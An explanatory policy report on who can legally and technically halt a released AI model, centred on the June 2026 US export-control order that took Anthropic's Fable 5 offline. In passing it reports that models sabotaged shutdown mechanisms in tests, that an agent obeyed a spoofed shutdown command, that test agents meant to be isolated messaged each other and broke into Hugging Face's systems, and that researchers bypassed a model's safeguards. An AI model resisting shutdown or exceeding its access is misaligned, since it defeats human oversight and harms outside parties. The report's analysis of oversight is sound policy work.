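# Which agency should have the power to halt a dangerous AI model

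## What it takes to stop a released model

A power to halt an AI model is a public body's legal authority to make a company stop some or all use of a model it has already released. Governments have held similar powers over medicines, aircraft, markets and banks for decades, but few have settled who holds this power over AI. When officials have halted an AI product, they have mostly used laws written for other purposes, such as export control and privacy laws. Whoever assigns the power first needs to know what has to be stopped and who is able to stop it.

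### Models, systems and the words for stopping them

A model is the trained AI itself, stored as files that contain its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and its architecture, which determines how a computer combines them. An AI system is a product or service built on one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model", in academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It proposes that the model should include only the trained weights and architecture, and that everything added to them, starting with the interface that handles inputs and outputs, should count as part of the system. Recital 97 of the EU's 2024 AI Act draws a similar boundary. According to the European Commission,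 an AI agent, which uses a model to plan a task and carry it out through software tools, typically counts as a system that contains a model.

Many products may run on one model, so an order against a single product leaves the model running in the others, while an order against the model also shuts down products that caused no trouble. Sun and colleagues cite Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The ban applied to the service, so the data may have stayed embedded in the model after the service came back.

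Stopping a released model also depends on who holds its weights. A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, so the provider can cut off customers' online access. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and no order to the provider removes the copies other people already have.

Suspension halts a model or system temporarily, until its provider meets stated conditions. Withdrawal and recall go further, and they differ in what happens to products already supplied. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 3(16) defines recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of one already available to deployers, the Act's word for organizations that use a system in their work. For hosted software, unlike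 physical products, the relevant measure is disabling rather than return. Article 3 defines both terms only for systems, although another article of the Act lets the Commission seek the recall of a model.

A halt can also be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to plan for dangerous models already on the market, sorts a developer's options into five groups: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, removing capabilities or features, forbidding particular uses, and shutdown. Shutdown ranges from pulling the model off the market to cutting power to the machines that host it or destroying the model. The paper is written for developers rather than regulators, and covers only models whose developer keeps control of access.

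O'Brien and colleagues worried most about the harm that shutting down a model could cause. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before many other products had come to depend on either. Once critical services depend on a model, switching it off can itself cause deaths, and they feared that companies would become less willing to do it as that dependence grew. They suggested regulatory oversight as one possible way to counter this reluctance.

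### Six places to interrupt an agent

A plain chatbot is fairly simple to stop, since little is left running once the model produces no more text. Agents are harder to stop because, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, the work is split between the model and a separate program. When asked to send an email, the model only outputs a request. The program, which holds the credentials for the email account, reads the request and sends the message. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers, and both depend on hardware and electricity that other parties may supply. Perez counts six places where someone could intervene.

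| Site | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider | The program may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Access to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere, and the model stays available to its other users |
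| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who acquires processors, not what runs on them |
| Power supply | Utility or data center | Effects outside the data center remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

No halt at any of these sites undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments. A thorough halt may therefore need several firms to act in a sensible order. Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and none that covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the chips or the power supply. His list of sites is not exhaustive. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, traded messages through a shared software repository, which was another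 place to intervene.

An agent may also work against the halt. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, first released in 2025, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that take priority over the user's. Those tests were contrived, and in a benchmark of benign, realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Agents can also obey a shutdown command they should refuse. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter, such as revoking a credential or severing a connection, and that somebody must check who is giving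 the command.

### Having the power, having the means

An agency may have the legal authority to halt a model, but the technical ability to stop it usually belongs to a firm. Suppose a company hosts one model on its own servers and has published the weights of another. In a country with no halting statute, the company could switch off its hosted model immediately, but no official could force it to. With such a statute, an agency could order the company to recall both models, but the company could not disable the copies of the published model that other people had downloaded.

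The effect of a lawful order also depends on what the developer is able to carry out. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To see what happens in practice, Perez studied the May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported AI harms and near harms. It held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. They coded each incident for whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Dropping the incidents in which AI was incidental left 1,213.

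Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, about 80%. Of the 241 stops, firms made 76 by their own decision, agencies or other executive bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms and cloud providers made 34, and automatic technical cutoffs made 32. Agencies and other executive bodies therefore ordered roughly a quarter of the stops, which is under 5% of all the incidents. For example, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021.

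These counts are somewhat uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Those scores are modest, though kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez settled the disagreements by his own ruling or by preset rules. Where neither applied, he decided against his own thesis; deciding the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

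The larger problem is probably the catalog. It lists failures that became public, so it is less likely to include systems that someone switched off in time. Stops are also hard to distinguish from late reactions. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots within days of one colliding with a child does not. The 80% figure supports the claim that intervention is uncommon among publicized harms, but it does not measure how often AI fails in general, much less how often attempts to halt a model fail.

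In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, someone had the means to stop the incident and did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible but no one had the means, and Perez recorded whether they lacked legal or institutional authority, or technology. Perez classified none of the incidents as unstoppable in principle.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
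|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Overall, authority was the missing element in 506 cases, or 80%, but that share depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez decided in advance to class harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, because a duty to remove the material and a remedy that works across borders were lacking. He also notes in his coding scheme that nobody can reliably screen such content beforehand, which someone else might call a technical gap. His own check reversed 78 cases and lowered the legal share to between 68% and 77%. The rule appears in both models' written reasons in 249 cases, and classing all of those as technical would lower the legal share to about 41%.

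The rule matters much less for physical harms and for agents, where the gap was mostly technical. Among systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, the gap was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents, so the evidence on agents that run on released models is thin. But it suggests that a halting statute could give an agency full authority over a system that nobody has built the means to stop. Requiring firms to maintain those means is a separate task from naming the agency.

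### What the law provides, and what it leaves open

Perez also surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, from statutes and international agreements to technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation, and only the EU AI Act covers the underlying general-purpose model.

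The figure of seven out of forty slightly overstates how rare these powers are. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and counting them as one entry gives seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those laws let an agency suspend an AI system. Even so, Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully sets out how to coordinate an interruption, what records to preserve, or when operation may resume.

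Whoever assigns the power has to fill those gaps, starting with who gives the order. Korea's older framework act lets the head of any central administrative agency request an emergency shutdown, which leaves no particular agency responsible for acting. The law must also define what triggers the order and whose evidence can establish it, since existing rules often leave the regulated firm to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. It must specify whether the order applies to the model's provider, the deployer, the cloud operator, or several of them, and how long it lasts before the agency must renew it or let the model back into service. It must also say who reviews the order, how quickly, and whether the model stays off during the review.

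## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's models offline

The US government halted two Anthropic models in June 2026 under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Under the definition Sun and colleagues propose, these were two systems built on one model, though the government's order called each a model.

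On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, warned administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Most of what is known about the next 24 hours comes from unnamed people on both sides, whose accounts appear in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

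The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the 90-minute deadline was part of the order. According to the Anthropic source, the deadline was given in the phone call and had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. The order took effect immediately.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a list of approved organizations and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases.

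### How an export rule switched off a model

A license requirement forbids a transaction until the government approves it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, usually imposes such requirements through public rules. It can also privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that certain exports now need a license. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and that BIS had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

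Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working in Anthropic's California office on a work visa would count.

Lutnick's letter required a license before any such person, anywhere, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not bar Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. A company that already verified its customers' nationality could presumably have kept serving Americans under the same order.

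Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. The government did not release it at the time, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The copy confirms press reports that it was an "is informed" letter. It also names the legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

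- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which BIS can require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, whereas the order covered every foreign person in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. It is also doubtful that using a hosted model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and a person prompting Fable 5 never receives its weights. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export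 controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

The government could reply that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein points out that this definition might cover a model's answers if they help someone build a cyberweapon. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs. The government might also argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though people can reverse-engineer it. The critics' argument seems stronger, but the question is unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive, and Commerce lifted the controls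 a week later after negotiating with Anthropic.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the bypass made a cyberweapon operable, and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The White House also claimed, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had earlier given a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to the company replied that Anthropic had revoked that access without being threatened.

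Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic later repeated the exercise, every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

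Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency finding from the same body. CAISI's conclusions before June 12, if it reached any, are still unknown.

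The public evidence on the technical question favors Anthropic, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from people to whom Anthropic showed the report. The comparison with other models suggests that halting Fable 5 alone did little for security, but a bypass that reaches harmless work may still be a sign that a later attempt could reach dangerous work.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and it has since drafted its own bill. It objected that this order met none of those conditions.

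### OpenAI's delayed release

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but held back its general release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts that group at around 20 government-approved organizations. Officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9.

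The public did not yet have the model, so this was a delay rather than a halt, and no order required it. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 also called for a voluntary system to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, but agencies had not finished building it. OpenAI said it was cooperating in the short term and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default."

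It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse, because its main rival's models had been taken offline two weeks earlier. In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, also questions how voluntary the reviews are after the action against Anthropic. If a company agrees to a request to delay a release because it fears similar action, there is no order for a court to examine.

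### Judging the halt

The letter came about a day after Amazon's warning, and the shutdown followed less than five hours later. The order worked after what the administration describes as failed attempts at persuasion.

The order's scope was much worse. Americans lost access even though the government had stated no objection to their using the models. Rival models with the abilities shown in Amazon's report stayed online. An administration official told Axios that those models did not reach the level Mythos had set, but according to Anthropic's evidence, the bypass had not unlocked anything specific to Mythos. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them might be needed to fix the problem.

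Accounts of the harm to hospitals differ. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals that had built Fable 5 into their workflows and lost it without warning. Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote only that hospitals "were piloting it," in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). His account is more plausible because the model had been public for only three days. Neither account reports an injured patient. The dependence that worried O'Brien and colleagues had barely begun, so the episode is weak evidence of what the same order would do a year after release.

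Foreign governments mostly drew a lesson about who can turn the models off. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had become a national security weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not address the question directly but spoke of building British strengths in AI, as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports. In July a Commons committee went further and cautioned that Britain might lose access even to models from friendly countries, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

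The order received little review at any stage. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Kessler testified that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. Lutnick's order ran "until further notice." On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent him twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would justify restoring access and who would decide.

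The restart was better organized than the halt. Access returned in stages and based on evidence, as Perez notes, but there is still no standard for that evidence, so another company in Anthropic's position would not know what it had to fix. In his June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not explain why they were appropriate. He also noted, without giving details, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases, and he kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time.

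Even so, the order arguably worked. It took a model offline while officials and the company examined a reported flaw, and the model returned within three weeks with that flaw largely fixed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warning of serious bypasses. The drawback was a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi called the evidence of a bypass dismal but argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. He also argued that the White House needs the power to demand this, with some deference in an emergency.

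Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that narrower measures would have worked as well. She says the government should have disclosed the flaw confidentially, allowed a fixed period for repairs and escalated only if they failed. She cites the return of Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted institutions as proof that officials had options short of a full shutdown. The administration could answer that it did ask for a fix first, but it allowed only hours for one and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the threat. She also warns that sudden shutdowns push foreign customers toward Chinese open-weight models, which no American agency can recall.

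Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes an AI licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration but considers what happened in June worse. He argues that an agency set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. That objection holds even if the officials were right about the danger.

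## Who can stop a model under existing United States law

Congress has never given a federal agency the power to halt an AI model for being dangerous, as Perez notes. An official who wants to stop a released model has to use an older statute about something else, such as consumer fraud, product safety or military supply. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal survey written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, reviewed eleven groups of such laws and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced models. A few agencies could plausibly attempt the smaller task of halting a single model.

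### Testing by agreement

CAISI probably knows more about new models than any other civilian agency, but it cannot halt any of them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, and tests models only with the companies' agreement. According to Perez, Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in making such agreements by May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

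If CAISI found a dangerous ability in a model already on the market, it could warn the developer and pass its evidence to an agency with legal powers. The developer could ignore the warning and stop cooperating.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government acted against Anthropic. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), spreads the work across several agencies:

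- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
- The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, design a voluntary framework for developers to share those models with the government. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role.
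- The Treasury also forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- CISA issues directives to protect civilian federal networks.
- The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Under the framework, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners," and the public release may come much later. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

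Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's later conduct, including the June order against Anthropic, a stark contradiction of that clause. Legally, it probably isn't, because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. The complaint is still fair as a matter of policy, since a developer reading the order on June 2 would not have expected to need the government's permission to keep a model online.

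The order also leaves open what happens if the testers still have objections when the 30 days run out. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, because the testing is voluntary. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the work. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the Treasury's expertise is in bank security, not AI security.

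Officials finalized the framework in August, but the White House had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers.

The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary in name only, and HSF Kramer raised a similar doubt about the reviews after the action against Anthropic. But an implicit threat is weaker than a license requirement. A developer willing to take the risk could still release its model, and the government would then need statutory authority to stop it.

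A second voluntary arrangement followed on September 29, when Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence," the president's new term for AI. Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding. It could still have some legal force, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers.

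### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power over AI products sold to the public. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge, which often takes more than a year and can end in an order to stop the practice. In urgent cases, section 13(b) lets it ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order or an injunction when it has reason to believe a company is breaking the law or is about to. A judge can grant a restraining order within days, so the FTC could in principle get a hosted model taken offline within a week if it already had the evidence. It has not yet done this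 to a general-purpose model.

The FTC has made companies destroy models. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. It had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them.

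A deletion order goes further than a ban on a service, such as Italy's against ChatGPT, because the company must destroy the model's weights. But the orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid came too late to count as emergency measures. Everalbum had already closed its app, and Rite Aid had stopped using its system more than three years before the settlement. Both cases concerned how the companies had treated people's images, and neither involved a model that was dangerous because of its capabilities.

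In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a feature of Rytr, an AI writing service, could flood the internet with fake reviews. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature, but the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside in December 2025. The FTC had argued that a company can act unfairly by supplying a tool that other people misuse, and it would need roughly the same argument against a model whose main danger is that hackers might use it.

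LawAI nevertheless ranks the FTC's consumer protection powers among the more promising existing authorities, and the agency is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked the probe to AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News also covered the subpoenas in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

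The FTC sent the demands on October 14, and each ran to more than 50 pages, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The same source said it also planned to compel top AI executives to testify.

These demands require companies to hand over evidence, but they don't require them to shut down any model. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may be building a deception case, which would be easier than an unfairness case. In the incidents Mascellino describes, models under test got into other organizations' systems, so the immediate victims were not the companies' customers. Even if a court accepted that a company had overstated its safeguards, it might order the company to correct its claims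 rather than take its models offline.

### Homeland Security, communications and product safety

CISA can protect civilian federal networks from a model by issuing binding directives to the agencies that run them, but it cannot switch the model off or end the public's access to it. In 2017 Homeland Security used such a directive to order agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, and it could do the same with an AI product. In an emergency, CISA could issue a directive within hours.

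Homeland Security can also help potential victims. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) explain that when a significant cyber incident is likely to occur imminently, the law makes money available from a response fund for vulnerability assessments, threat hunting and similar work. They think the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. A statute for halting models might use a similar trigger, but the existing law pays for defenses and gives nobody the power to stop the release.

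In practice, the company under attack may have to stop the model itself. In July 2026, 700 of OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face's own defenses stopped them. According to Perez, Hugging Face did not know where the attack came from when it stopped it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio, telephone and cable networks. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The rule applies to callers and does not let the FCC withdraw the model that produced the voice. The agency also has little authority over online services. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not regulate even broadband providers as common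 carriers, and chatbots are further removed from the networks it regulates.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission has the power to recall physical goods. If a household product poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury, the commission can ask a federal court to order a recall or seize the product. Otherwise, unless the company agrees to a recall, the commission must usually hold a hearing before ordering one. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers "articles" sold to consumers, which would include a talking toy but perhaps not a chatbot on a website. If a toy that ran on a hosted model gave children lethal advice, the commission could recall the toy, but the model would keep running in every other product that used it. The commission has not recalled a general-purpose model, and a model that helped criminals attack a bank would fall outside its authority.

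### Emergency powers of the president

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the president to block transactions in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. An order can then take effect immediately. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based partly on IEEPA to bar Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States, which is close to withdrawing the software from the market. A foreign AI provider could face the same treatment.

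The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is poorly suited to an American model that Americans use. It also exempts personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges relied on those exemptions in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and an AI company would surely cite them. LawAI considers IEEPA a promising authority, whereas Ball and Frazier dismiss it in a sentence. They disagree less than it appears, because Ball and Frazier were considering whether the president could make American companies submit models for vetting, while LawAI was considering control of the technology in general.

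The Defense Production Act lets the president influence American industry for national defense. Biden used its information-gathering section in a 2023 executive order that made developers report on their most powerful models, and Trump revoked the order in 2025. LawAI describes how a president might go further by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or by ordering a company to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Both would be extraordinarily aggressive. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and neither measure would directly shut down a model already on the market.

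Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act to increase production. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, cites the pandemic response, clean energy and, under Trump, minerals as examples. Ball and Frazier stress that Congress wrote the law in 1950 to compel production, so using it to stop a product would reverse its purpose.

Most of the act will also lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) set that date in the Senate's text of a temporary spending bill, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the measure became law in September. A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, including section 708, which lets the president approve voluntary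 agreements between companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a joint pause. The part of the act most useful for slowing AI may therefore depend on the companies' consent.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act also allows the president, after proclaiming a war or national emergency, to suspend certain FCC rules and close radio stations, a category that does not include data centers. LawAI puts this power among the less promising authorities, and Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would accept it as a basis for reviewing AI models.

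### Refusing to buy a model

The government can stop using a model much more easily than it can stop everyone else from using it. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk." According to the Brennan Center, the department did this after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, and the administration continued to defend it in court.

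The designation concerned who could do business with the military. It did not require Anthropic to withdraw anything from the public, and the company released Fable 5 worldwide in June while the dispute continued. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions and did not object that it was too dangerous to use.

The government could come close to halting a model by applying a purchasing ban broadly enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have cut off the computing power Anthropic gets from Amazon. Losing its servers would stop a hosted model as surely as a recall order would. But a law about what the military buys is a weak basis for cutting off a company's private suppliers, and using it this way would leave the decision to the military, a customer that has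 its own dispute with the company.

### State laws, attorneys general and courts

The states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier models, the most capable ones. But Perez finds that their AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and give officials no power to interrupt a system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't authorize the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to take a model offline.

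New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with changes that removed this ban.

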